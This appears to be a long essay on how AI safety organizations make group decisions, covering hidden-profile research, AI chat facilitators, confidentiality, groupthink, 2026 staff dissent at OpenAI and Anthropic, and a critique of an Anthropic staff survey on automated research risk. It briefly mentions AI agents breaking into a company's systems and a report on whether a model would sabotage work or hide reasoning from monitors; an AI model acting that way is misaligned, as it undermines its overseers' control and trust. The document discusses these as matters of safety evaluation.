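Shared facts are more likely to come up even if nobody prefers them, because more people can mention them. Suppose each person who knows a fact has an independent 30% chance of bringing it up. A fact that only Ana knows comes up 30% of the time. A fact that all three people know comes up unless none of them mentions it, so its chance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. On average, the group will hear 2.6 of the four reasons to accept and 1.8 of the six reasons to decline.

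Each member then leaves knowing the original four reasons to accept, their own two reasons to decline, and on average 1.2 of their colleagues' four reasons to decline. With 4 reasons to accept and 3.2 to decline, the typical member still wants to accept. Members would have to mention more than half of what they know before the typical member changed sides.

Hiring more people widens the gap between shared and unshared facts. In a group of twelve, a fact everyone knows has a 99% chance of coming up, while a fact only one person knows still has a 30% chance. Sharika and colleagues report that larger groups tend to talk longer and spend more of the discussion on shared information, but don't necessarily make better decisions.

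In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts, as usual, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. A chair therefore may not need to cut off talk about familiar facts, and asking for new ones seems more useful.

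Once a fact has been mentioned, people also repeat it more if it is shared. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people fail to correct for this repetition. People also find a fact more persuasive when someone else confirms it. Two colleagues can confirm Ben's statement that the company will pay for the computing, but nobody else was there when the company asked Ana to cut a finding. People discount facts that contradict their first preference. They tend to argue for that preference, so Ana may never mention the request if she came to the meeting in favor of accepting.

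Getting every fact into the discussion is not enough. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about a hiring decision, then a written record of a discussion that included all the facts. The participants hardly ever found the best candidate. They had every fact and nobody had pressured them, so the failures must come partly from how people weigh new facts after forming a view.

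### Disagreement, and preferences stated too early

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested whether groups do better when their members disagree at the start (*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, 2006). Students played a committee choosing a pilot for an airline. Each read part of the information about four candidates and privately picked one. The researchers then formed groups of three based on those picks.

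| Members' choices before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three favored the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody was right | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one person was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

All 19 groups whose members had complete information chose the best candidate. Disagreeing groups with two opinions did not differ measurably from those with three. Disagreeing groups talked for about 26 minutes and brought up 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed.

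The 26% is the most interesting of these figures because no one in those groups favored the best candidate at the start. Groups whose members favored different wrong candidates did better than groups whose members favored the same wrong one. Stasser and Titus had looked for this effect and not found it, but they tried to create disagreement by varying what students read, and the students' preferences only loosely matched the intended ones. The 62% may overstate how much one correct member helps a group. Few students favored the best candidate on partial information, so the researchers could not assign them entirely at random, and those students may have been unusually good judges.

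One of the groups that agreed mentioned no facts. Its members said whom they preferred, found that they all preferred the same person, and ended the discussion. Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt titled a 2010 paper *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*. Many strategy meetings invite this problem by opening with a round of "where does everyone stand?" People then bargain over the positions they have heard and never discuss the reasons for them.

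Staff should still write down their independent impressions before a meeting, but one person could collect the notes and hold them back until the group has gone through the facts. That person would see whether anybody disagrees. If nobody does, the group may be right, or it may be in the same position as the groups that succeeded 7% of the time, and nobody can tell which from the notes. The person holding the notes could then postpone the decision and ask each member what they know that might count against it.

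### Experienced people and close colleagues

Most of these participants were students. Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, gave a similar hiring task to 141 paid board members of Dutch nonprofits, who are much more like the people who run AI safety organizations. Of the 42 groups of three that reached a decision, eight (19%) chose the best candidate. In 35 groups, at least two members had favored the same candidate before the discussion, and 29 of those groups chose that person.

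The board members were confident in their decisions and satisfied with how they had made them, but neither feeling was related to whether they were right. When one member had favored the best candidate at the start, the group chose that candidate in only 2 of 16 cases, compared with 62% for the students. But the students had no time limit and knew that each of them held unique information, while the board members had 15 minutes and did not know this.

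Half of the boards used a discussion procedure, in which either each member had to represent one candidate or the board filled in a sheet of strengths and weaknesses. Members of these boards felt they had weighed the arguments better, but 3 of the 21 boards chose the best candidate, compared with 5 of 21 without a procedure. The difference is too small to show that the procedures did harm, but it does show that staff can't judge a meeting by how thorough it felt.

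In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups identify the culprit in a crime. Strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. When each member held unique clues, groups that included people who knew one another did best, because they pooled what they knew while the strangers only combined their opinions. Closeness among staff at an AI safety nonprofit may therefore help them share information, even though it also makes their errors correlate.

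Closeness won't help if someone has a reason to keep quiet. *Too Much Trust in Group Decisions* (2020) compared discussion with information markets, in which people trade on what they believe and the price combines their knowledge. Groups solved hidden profiles better than markets when members had no conflicts of interest, but worse when they did. People trusted groups more than markets either way. Maciejovsky, one of the researchers, told UC Riverside (2020) that abstract mechanisms like markets are hard to trust at first. When an evaluator is deciding whether to work with a company, an employee who hopes to be hired by that company has such a conflict, and so does one whose own project would lose its engineers to the collaboration.

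### AI facilitators

Several researchers have asked whether an AI model can get people to share more of what they know. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) had 281 groups of five choose a city for a sporting event in a ten-minute text chat. There were ten facts about each of three invented cities, and the facts each member received made the same second-best city look best. Some groups had no help, and some saw a message urging everyone to share. Others had either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds, called on quiet members by name and kept a tally of pros and cons.

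Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without it. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the assisted groups, compared with 39% of the unaided groups. But 23% of the assisted groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of the unaided groups, a difference that could easily be chance. If the groups had counted the good and bad points raised in their own chats, about 60% would have chosen the best city, with or without the AI. So in around half of the groups that failed to choose it, the necessary facts had already come up in the chat. Points about the city that everyone had initially favored were also more closely linked to the final choice than points about the best city.

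*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reported a better result in an experiment where 138 groups of three chose among candidates for a faculty job. GPT-5 read the chat and, whenever someone posted, rated how useful it would be to summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative. It acted only if one of these scored above 70 out of 100. In some groups it wrote to everyone, and in others to each member privately. Both versions raised the share of groups that chose correctly from 33% to 57%.

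This result did not come mainly from the facilitator drawing out hidden facts. Groups without a facilitator revealed on average 1.7 of the six facts about the best candidate that only one member knew. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed 2.3, and those with private facilitators revealed 1.9, which was not clearly different from having no facilitator. Part of the gain may also come from the scoring, which counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. If two members had already found the answer, persuading the third would turn a failure into a success.

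Córdova's task was easier in one important respect: members' information did not push them all toward the same wrong candidate. It did in Alsobay's experiment, and Schulz-Hardt's students almost always failed in that situation. An AI safety organization whose staff already agree should therefore expect a result closer to Alsobay's than to Córdova's. Neither experiment shows how a facilitator would affect colleagues who know one another, or a discussion of a question without a correct answer. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are now old models, and a newer one might be better at detecting when a group has ignored a fact that someone mentioned.

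### Facts that people may not share

The members of these laboratory groups were free to tell one another everything, but people who work on AI safety often aren't. An organization that tests an unreleased model may have to sign a nondisclosure agreement and share the details only with staff on that project. Security rules at an AI company can keep a safety researcher from knowing what another team is training. Someone who has changed jobs may still have to keep a former employer's information confidential. In the example, Ana's contract could forbid her to describe the last project, and Chloe may have heard about the five days in confidence.

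Secrecy can create a hidden profile when a fact is more likely to stay secret because of what it shows. If companies chose at random which facts to keep secret, the secret facts would mostly point the same way as the public ones, and colleagues who didn't know them would lose only some precision. But a company that looks for unflattering implications before it publishes anything, as a former OpenAI employee described, will release more reassuring facts than alarming ones. An evaluator's whole staff will then know the reassuring facts, while only one or two people know the withheld ones. Secrecy can also hide reassuring facts, for example when a company conceals how a safeguard works so that attackers can't study it.

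People can also withhold more than the rules require. Córdova and colleagues mention the American agencies that each held clues to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The official commission blamed "human or systemic resistance to sharing information" for their failure to connect the clues. Staff should therefore reread what they signed, since an agreement that covers a model's test results may not cover how long the company took to answer an email.

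People can report how much secret facts matter without revealing the facts themselves. Suppose that each reason in the example multiplies the odds of its side by 1.5, and the odds start even. Each person has four reasons to accept and two to decline, so the odds in favor of accepting are 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. If all three report 69%, the group will accept. Now suppose they instead agree on the four shared reasons, which give odds of about 5 to 1 in favor of accepting, and each then reports only the effect of what they alone know.

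| What the members report | Resulting probability that accepting is better |
|---|---|
| Overall views, averaged | 69% |
| Only the effect of their private facts (each divides the odds by 2.25) | 31% |
| All the facts | 31% |

The group reaches the right answer without hearing any confidential facts. METR did something similar on a larger scale when it published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration even though Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence.

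The method requires colleagues to trust Ana a great deal. They can't examine her reasons, so the group loses the checking that makes argument useful, and she may misjudge how much her own facts should count. If Ana and Ben have both seen the same confidential report, the group will count it twice unless they say so. Reporting the effect can also reveal the secret. If only one company's test results are under discussion and Ana says they make her far more worried, she has disclosed roughly what they showed. Some agreements would forbid that, and no experiment in this literature seems to have tested groups under such limits.

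Several of the ordinary remedies don't require anyone to disclose confidential information. Colleagues can hold back their preferences and prepare for the meeting. Summarizing earlier research, PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* reports that people mention more of what only they know if they have been asked to recall relevant information beforehand. People under a nondisclosure agreement can also use this preparation to sort out what they may say. Where the agreements allow it, an organization can record who has access to which company's material, so that a decision-maker knows whom to ask.

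Asking is especially important with security compartments, because someone inside one may not know that a decision elsewhere depends on what they have seen. The decision-maker can send them a specific question, such as "Would you plan on getting ten days with the next model?", and ask for a probability. Alternatively, the people who have seen the confidential material can make the decision themselves. They will have the most facts, but there may be only two of them, and they will usually be those who have worked most closely with the company.

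An AI facilitator can also work without being given confidential information. Córdova's facilitator saw the candidates' ratings only when someone typed them into the chat, and Córdova and colleagues suggest that this suits groups that can't share sensitive data with an AI. But the facilitator read the whole conversation. An evaluator that discussed one AI company's unreleased model in front of a competitor's assistant would probably break its agreement with that company, so the evaluator would need a model running on its own computers.

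The best time to deal with the problem is before signing. An evaluator could ask for a clause that lets its project staff tell a few named colleagues whether the confidential material should make them more or less willing to work with the company again. With such a clause, Ana could have warned Ben and Chloe without describing the finding she had to cut.

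## Silence, hierarchy and organized dissent

A contract kept Ana from describing the finding she had to cut. But people also keep quiet about things they are free to say, often because the director favors a plan or everyone else in the room seems content. The best-known explanation is groupthink, a theory the Yale psychologist Irving Janis published in 1972.

### Janis's theory

Janis studied American foreign-policy disasters, including the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 the United States landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy's advisers were capable, and some privately doubted the plan. The historian Arthur Schlesinger wrote to Kennedy opposing it but said little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took Schlesinger aside and told him to stop pressing because the president had made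 up his mind.

Janis thought that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop judging their options realistically. He described the conditions that cause this, its symptoms, and the failures that follow.

| | What Janis described |
|---|---|
| Conditions | A close-knit group; isolation from outsiders; a leader who promotes a favored option; no settled method for weighing options; members with similar backgrounds; stress, with little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's |
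| Symptoms | A feeling of invulnerability; unquestioned belief in the group's morality; explaining away warnings; stereotyped views of opponents; self-censorship; an illusion that everyone agrees; pressure on doubters; members who shield the group from unwelcome facts |
| Failures | Too few options and aims considered; no study of the favored plan's risks; no second look at rejected options; a thin search for information; a biased reading of it; no fallback plan |

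Many AI safety organizations meet several of these conditions, and journalists' accounts of Anthropic suggest some of the symptoms. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) excerpts a Washington Post report based on interviews with more than a dozen people. According to the report, chief executive Dario Amodei leads through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, and staff treat several of his beliefs as obvious. Recruits had to pass a "culture interview". A former employee said that people there see themselves as the responsible ones, so they think it is responsible for the company to gain more power.

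That description could match half the items on Janis's list, but a description of a good hospital or a winning election campaign probably could too.

### Which parts of the theory held up

In 1993, Ramon Aldag and Sally Riggs Fuller objected that researchers had mostly looked for groupthink in known fiascos. Someone who knows that a plan failed will find self-censorship and wishful thinking in the records, and may not look for them in a plan that worked. Janis did compare his disasters with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, but he knew how those had ended too. Roderick Kramer later used newly released records to argue that Kennedy's decisions on Cuba owed more to political calculation than to a wish for harmony.

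Janis thought the closeness of a group was the most important condition for groupthink, but experiments have supported it least. In 1977 Matie Flowers had teams of students handle an imaginary school crisis. She trained some leaders to state their own solution first and discourage others, and some to invite every view. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members were friends or strangers made no difference. Philip Tetlock and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1992 when they had raters describe the groups in Janis's historical cases. Faults in structure and procedure, such as a leader who pushed a favored option, were associated with the symptoms of groupthink, while closeness and stress were not.

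James Esser's 1998 review of case studies and experiments on groupthink found few studies, even 25 years after the theory appeared, and most had tested only a few parts of it. Support for closeness as a cause was weak, and support for directive leadership was better. Esser thought the theory had been valuable mainly for the research and ideas it prompted. On this evidence, a safety nonprofit has little reason to worry that its staff are friends, but it has reason to care how its director runs meetings.

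There is also good evidence that fear of disapproval keeps people from dissenting. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people matched the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. They went along with it 37% of the time, and much less often when they could write their answers privately. In a 2003 study, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Many feared being seen as negative. The sample was small, but the respondents were describing their own jobs rather than a laboratory task.

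### Reputational cascades

In the information cascades described earlier, Chloe says yes because the verdicts before hers have persuaded her. In a reputational cascade, she still thinks the answer is no but says yes to protect her standing. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein analyzed such cascades in 1999. Each person who hides a doubt makes the next person's doubt look more eccentric, so speaking up becomes riskier as the apparent agreement grows.

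Suppose seven of an organization's ten staff privately doubt a plan. One would object if one other person already had, another if two had, and so on up to seven. Nobody is willing to go first, so the plan passes without objection. If each of the seven had needed one fewer person to object before them, the most willing would have gone first and the rest would have followed, even though their opinions of the plan were the same.

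People who hide their doubts may also punish those who voice theirs. Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy had participants taste samples of the same wine after others had claimed that one sample was better. Participants who had gone along with the claim then rated a lone dissenter harshly when the group could see their ratings, but not when the ratings were private. They seem to have criticized the dissenter to show that their own stated opinion was sincere.

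A director needs to know how readily people speak up before drawing any conclusion from a quiet meeting. Suppose twelve staff review a plan that, before the review, is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Each person has a 60% chance of having a doubt about the plan if it is flawed and a 30% chance if it is sound.

| Chance that a person with a doubt voices it | Plan is sound, if nobody objects | Plan is sound, if one person objects |
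|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 91% | 81% |
| 10% | 59% | 41% |

In a group of twelve where everyone speaks freely, a single objection hardly matters, because the other eleven would have objected if they had seen a problem, but where people rarely speak up, the same objection makes the plan more likely flawed than sound. The table assumes that people's doubts arise independently. If all twelve shared a blind spot, their silence would be even weaker evidence that the plan is sound.

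The director can't tell from the meeting which row applies, but can get a rough idea by asking everyone to write down anonymously whether they have a doubt. If seven say yes and only one raised a doubt in the meeting, the organization is near the bottom row.

### Firings and resignations in 2026

A public dispute over dissent in AI safety began on October 1, 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three researchers wrote to the company's safety oversight groups that they feared communications about their dismissals had chilled a culture of open disagreement.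 Korbak said the company had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its own AI agents. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

Neither side has published enough for an outsider to decide who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and a company that can't rely on it will be slower to let evaluators in. But the dismissals could discourage dissent even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, because the remaining staff's willingness to object depends on what they think they could be fired for. Someone who knows that a colleague lost a job over contact with an evaluator, but not which message was the problem, may send fewer messages. Nobody has published data on whether this happened, such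 as a count of internal objections before and after the dismissals.

Other reporting from the same week shows OpenAI researchers arguing openly and sometimes winning. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticized. Employees also said they had helped move the company toward supporting regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the company's policy positions were ultimately based on what it saw in its own technology.

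Curi attributes the researchers' influence to their scarcity, since some earn hundreds of millions of dollars and could work anywhere. Most AI safety workers have much less leverage. A junior employee who raised the same objection at a nonprofit with one large funder could lose their salary, a reference and the goodwill of their next employer.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly in September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but not fake. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he left two months before his equity would have vested. That is good evidence that he meant what he said,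 though he could still be wrong about the risk.

Several colleagues who were still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's concerns. Amodei responded in a television interview that Coxon had not mainly been criticizing Anthropic. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), a highly critical article, reports that Coxon rejected this description almost immediately.

By late November the disagreement at both companies extended to whether to release, or even train, more powerful models. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Some thought researchers could fix the safety problems, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow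 releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

### Doubts that people don't know they have

Fear is not the only reason employees stay silent. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), who led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic, writes that he left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for the company's existence. He says he was already questioning its effect on the world before he left, but saw the full extent of his own motivated reasoning only afterward.

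Zarkesh's explanation is that Anthropic builds powerful AI largely because it does not trust its competitors to lead, so anyone there who comes to think better of OpenAI has less reason to think their own work is justified. That is especially uncomfortable for people who have built their lives around doing good, which gives them a motive to keep thinking badly of competitors. He adds that a bias becomes hard to notice when intelligent, well-meaning colleagues share it.

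An anonymous survey would not have caught this, because he would have answered it sincerely. But his letter can't establish that he sees more clearly now. He spent the three months after leaving in hundreds of conversations with people at other AI companies, in AI safety and in the media, and they have shared assumptions too. He also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit, including for delaying the training of its next frontier model and moving researchers into safety work. The letter does describe a specific mechanism that people still at the company can check for. They could ask themselves what evidence would make them trust a competitor more, and whether any of it has already appeared.

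### What a public departure can show

A record of public departures omits employees who stayed and those who left with the same doubts but were unwilling to be named. The former employees who spoke to the Washington Post asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, but this doesn't show how often the company retaliates.

Outsiders can't tell how many employees doubt a company's strategy by counting its public critics. Suppose two companies each have 200 people working on safety. At one, 20 doubt the strategy and one in ten of those says so publicly. At the other, 100 have doubts and one in fifty says so. Outsiders see two critics at each company. Similarly, a company may have no public critics because its staff are content or because they are afraid to speak out.

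For the same reason, open disagreement is partly a good sign about an organization. In 2026, people at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed with their leaders, some of them openly while keeping their jobs, and dissent sometimes changed a decision. But some people who objected suffered serious consequences or feared them. Small nonprofits get much less press attention, so we can infer very little from the lack of similar stories about them.

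### Assigned critics and real dissenters

Janis recommended assigning at least one group member to argue against the favored plan. In a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that this devil's advocate method led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation with no critique. He found less consistent support for a more elaborate method in which a group debates two opposing plans. In a 1986 experiment with business students, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that both methods produced better recommendations than seeking consensus. But the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together, which matters to an organization whose staff must carry out the decision.

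Real dissent seems to work better than appointing a devil's advocate. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people who actually held a minority view with people playing devil's advocate. The real dissenters prompted more original thinking, while the devil's advocates tended to make listeners think up more arguments for the view they already held. In a 2002 study of 201 employees and managers in groups of three, Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey reported that real disagreement did more than an appointed devil's advocate to reduce groups' tendency to look only for information that supported their preference.

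The table above suggests one reason. A colleague's sincere objection is evidence that someone has examined the plan and found it wanting, so it doubles the odds that the plan is flawed. An assigned critic would have objected to any plan, so listeners learn only from the argument itself.

A real dissenter can help even when wrong. In one version of Asch's experiment, an actor broke with the majority by giving an answer even further from the truth, and participants then gave wrong answers only 9% of the time. Seeing anyone disagree seems to have made it easier for them to trust their own eyes. This fits the finding that hidden-profile groups did better when members started out favoring different wrong candidates.

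An organization can't order someone to disagree sincerely, but it can collect written views before the meeting to find out who already disagrees, then ask that person to prepare the case against the plan, with time and help. If nobody disagrees, an outsider who does is probably a better choice than a colleague who has to pretend. Assigning a devil's advocate still has the advantage of protecting the speaker. A junior researcher with real doubts can voice them in that role without seeming disloyal, although colleagues may then discount them as a performance.

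### Imagining that the plan has failed

The premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularized, gives that protection to everyone at once. The leader asks the team to imagine that the plan went ahead and failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes writing down why, and then they take turns reading their reasons aloud. Staff at an evaluator could imagine that it is December 2028 and their partnership with an AI company has ended in public embarrassment. Ben could then mention, without appearing to oppose the partnership, that two engineers may leave.

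Klein wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it. The figure comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people who treated an outcome as certain gave more reasons for it, and more concrete ones. Nobody could check whether those reasons were correct, so the study doesn't quite support Klein's claim.

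A later test came closer to how premortems are used in practice. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 people assess a plan for handling a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons or simply criticizing it did. That is an improvement only if they had been too confident, and the experiment had no outcome to check their confidence against. The best argument for premortems is that they take little effort and make doubts easier to voice. In the earlier table, the director would learn much more from silence if doubters spoke up half the time rather than one time in ten.

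### Leaders who speak last

Flowers's result and the practice of letting junior judges vote first both support asking the most senior person to hold back. Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick found in experiments published in 2013 that formal leaders who felt powerful talked more, and that their teams performed worse. The effect disappeared when the researchers reminded leaders that everyone on the team might have something to contribute.

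Speaking last does little if staff already know what the leader thinks. A director who has sent a memo in favor of a partnership can't appear neutral by staying quiet when staff later discuss it. At Anthropic, where Amodei's views reach staff through essays and regular talks, hardly anyone could take his silence in a meeting to mean he was undecided. Small nonprofits have the same problem, because a founder's published views are often the reason people applied. A leader with published views could instead name a specific part they are unsure of and ask for the case against it.

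### Internal review teams

Some companies make criticism a permanent job. Evan Hubinger introduced Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team in January 2024 as a group that would look for ways the company's safety methods and tests could fail. In 2025, the team wrote an internal review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would sabotage people's work.

Anthropic gave an unredacted draft of that review to METR, which was also assessing the report. METR says in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that it asked Anthropic whether any employees had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Sharing the draft makes internal dissent harder to hide, because an outsider can compare what internal critics wrote with what the company published.

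The issue counts in METR's review concern the outside critique, not the internal one. An earlier version listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had dealt with some of the original issues, and some of the final ones were new. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic's report might be overconfident about how reliably monitoring would catch hidden reasoning. Criticism therefore improved the report's arguments without changing its conclusion, as we would expect if the conclusion was right. This doesn't show whether the process would have overturned a wrong conclusion.

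Internal reviewers can see confidential material that outsiders can't, and they know where the weak points are. But they work for the company, went through the same hiring process as their colleagues and often own its shares, so they are likely to share some of its errors. Hubinger wrote publicly in September 2026 that AI development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. This suggests that a leading internal critic can speak bluntly, but he was quoting an essay by Amodei that argued for slowing down. A harder test would be a published review in which the team rejects a conclusion the chief executive wants.

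A nonprofit with twelve staff can't afford a separate review team, but it could trade reviewers with another organization. Before either made a large decision, someone from the other would read the plan and write the strongest case against it. The reviewer would need access to the relevant documents, and should not be hoping for a job or a grant from the people whose plan they are reading.

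## A worked case: a staff survey used to rule out a danger threshold

In the spring of 2026, METR reviewed one of Anthropic's decisions from outside the company and published its objections. The decision rested mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. Anthropic had shown METR the survey questions, so outsiders can see in unusual detail how the company turned those opinions into a finding about danger.

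### Why Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of whether its models could help cause a catastrophe. One danger it considers is a model that does research so well that technology, especially AI, advances faster than people can manage. For February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. The argument was that Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, a grade the company calls L4, and so was far from automating research as a whole.

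Automated tests no longer settled whether Opus 4.6 was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. It came close to the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence only if the score had been below 0.6, a threshold the test's designer had chosen by judgment.

Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it carry out long tasks) could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. A probability above 50% would meet the threshold. The company deliberately surveyed infrastructure staff as well as researchers. It reported that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Staff said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and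 lacked the organizational context to set priorities.

The same staff estimated that the model made them 30% to 700% more productive, with a median of 100%. People whose estimates differ that much either do very different work or mean different things by "productive", which is a reason to be careful with their other answers.

### From eleven answers to sixteen

According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is a stricter level of safeguards than Opus 4.6 had. Staff read in the opening line that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The most important question was in a table with a label about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so staff learned what the company expected before they answered.

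Eleven people chose the lowest answer offered, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five answered something else. Anthropic then sent direct messages only to those five, whose answers implied more risk. It concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had grown more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no.

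| | Under 50% | Another answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After the follow-up | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| As Anthropic reported it | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Following up with only the five worried respondents biases the count even if every conversation is fair, because it can lower the number of worried people but never raise it. If Anthropic was right that several of the five had misread the question, some of the other eleven probably misread it too. One of them might have had a harder threshold in mind, such as replacing a senior researcher, and would have raised their estimate if asked. People may also find it harder to defend a worrying answer to a colleague than to tick a box.

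In Anthropic's favor, it had disclosed the five first answers when it released the model, and it gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-ups. From those summaries, METR had no reason to think that anyone had put strong pressure on the five. METR classed the follow-up and the survey's wording as minor issues and the miscounted answer as a significant one. It dropped the objection about the miscount from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence.

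### What sixteen answers can bound

METR also classed the 50% cutoff as a significant issue. If each respondent had a definite probability in mind, very different groups of staff would have produced the same result.

| What 16 staff believe | Average | Number at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone says 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Eight say 5%, eight say 45% | 25% | 0 |
| Everyone says 45% | 45% | 0 |
| Fifteen say 1%, one says 60% | 4.7% | 1 |

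The fourth group is far less worried than the third, but it is the only one in which Anthropic would have found anyone who thought the model met the threshold. One person didn't answer, which further raises the highest average consistent with the survey. If that person thought a replacement was certain and the other fifteen were just under 50%, the average would have been about 53%.

Anthropic had defined the threshold as a probability above 50%, so answers of "under 50%" are relevant to whether the model crossed it. But they can't support the further conclusion that the risk is "very low". A 45% chance of an AI that can replace entry-level researchers by May would be below the threshold, but few people would call that risk very low.

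The answers also say something about what the rest of the staff would have said. If the 16 had been a random sample and none thought the model met the threshold, then with 95% confidence fewer than 17% of all technical staff thought so:

1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

If the missing answer was a yes, the limit rises to about 26%. In the first answers, before anyone received a message, 5 of the 16 answered yes, which is consistent with about 11% to 59% of the staff holding that view. But Anthropic did not choose the 16 at random, and all these figures measure how common an opinion was, not whether it was right.

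Having 16 respondents helps less than it seems to if their errors were correlated. At a correlation of 0.2, they were no more informative than four independent judges, and at 0.5, than two. They worked for the same company and were judging the same model, in some cases from experience with earlier versions. METR also doubted that they could judge it well. Its own randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it skeptical of what people say about AI's effect on their work, and especially of guesses about how far better tools could improve a model that respondents had not used for long.

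METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. By then METR had tested the model itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. The survey had asked for a three-month forecast, and those three months were more or less over when METR published in May. METR therefore agreed partly because it had seen how the forecast turned out, which Anthropic could not have done in February.

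### A better survey

METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, an answer option such as "under 1%" or a free choice of percentage, and a record of what access each person had to the model and for how long. It also criticized the unequal follow-up, and the natural fix is to follow up with everyone equally.

| | Anthropic's survey | A redesigned survey |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Says the answers help rule a safeguard level out or in | Describes the model and the task |
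| Main question | Under a label about abilities "we don't expect to see" | "What is the chance that, by May 1, Opus 4.6 with modest improvements to its tools could do an entry-level researcher's job?" |
| Answers | Lowest is "under 50%" | Any percentage |
| Respondents | 16 | 60, chosen at random, with their access recorded |
| Follow-up | Direct messages to five people | The same written question to everyone |
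| Missing answers | One counted as a no | Reported as missing |

If the answers were percentages, the company could publish the average and the highest, and readers could see whether "very low" was a fair description. Someone with no stake in the result should send the follow-up without knowing who gave which answer, as in the anonymous rounds of the Delphi method.

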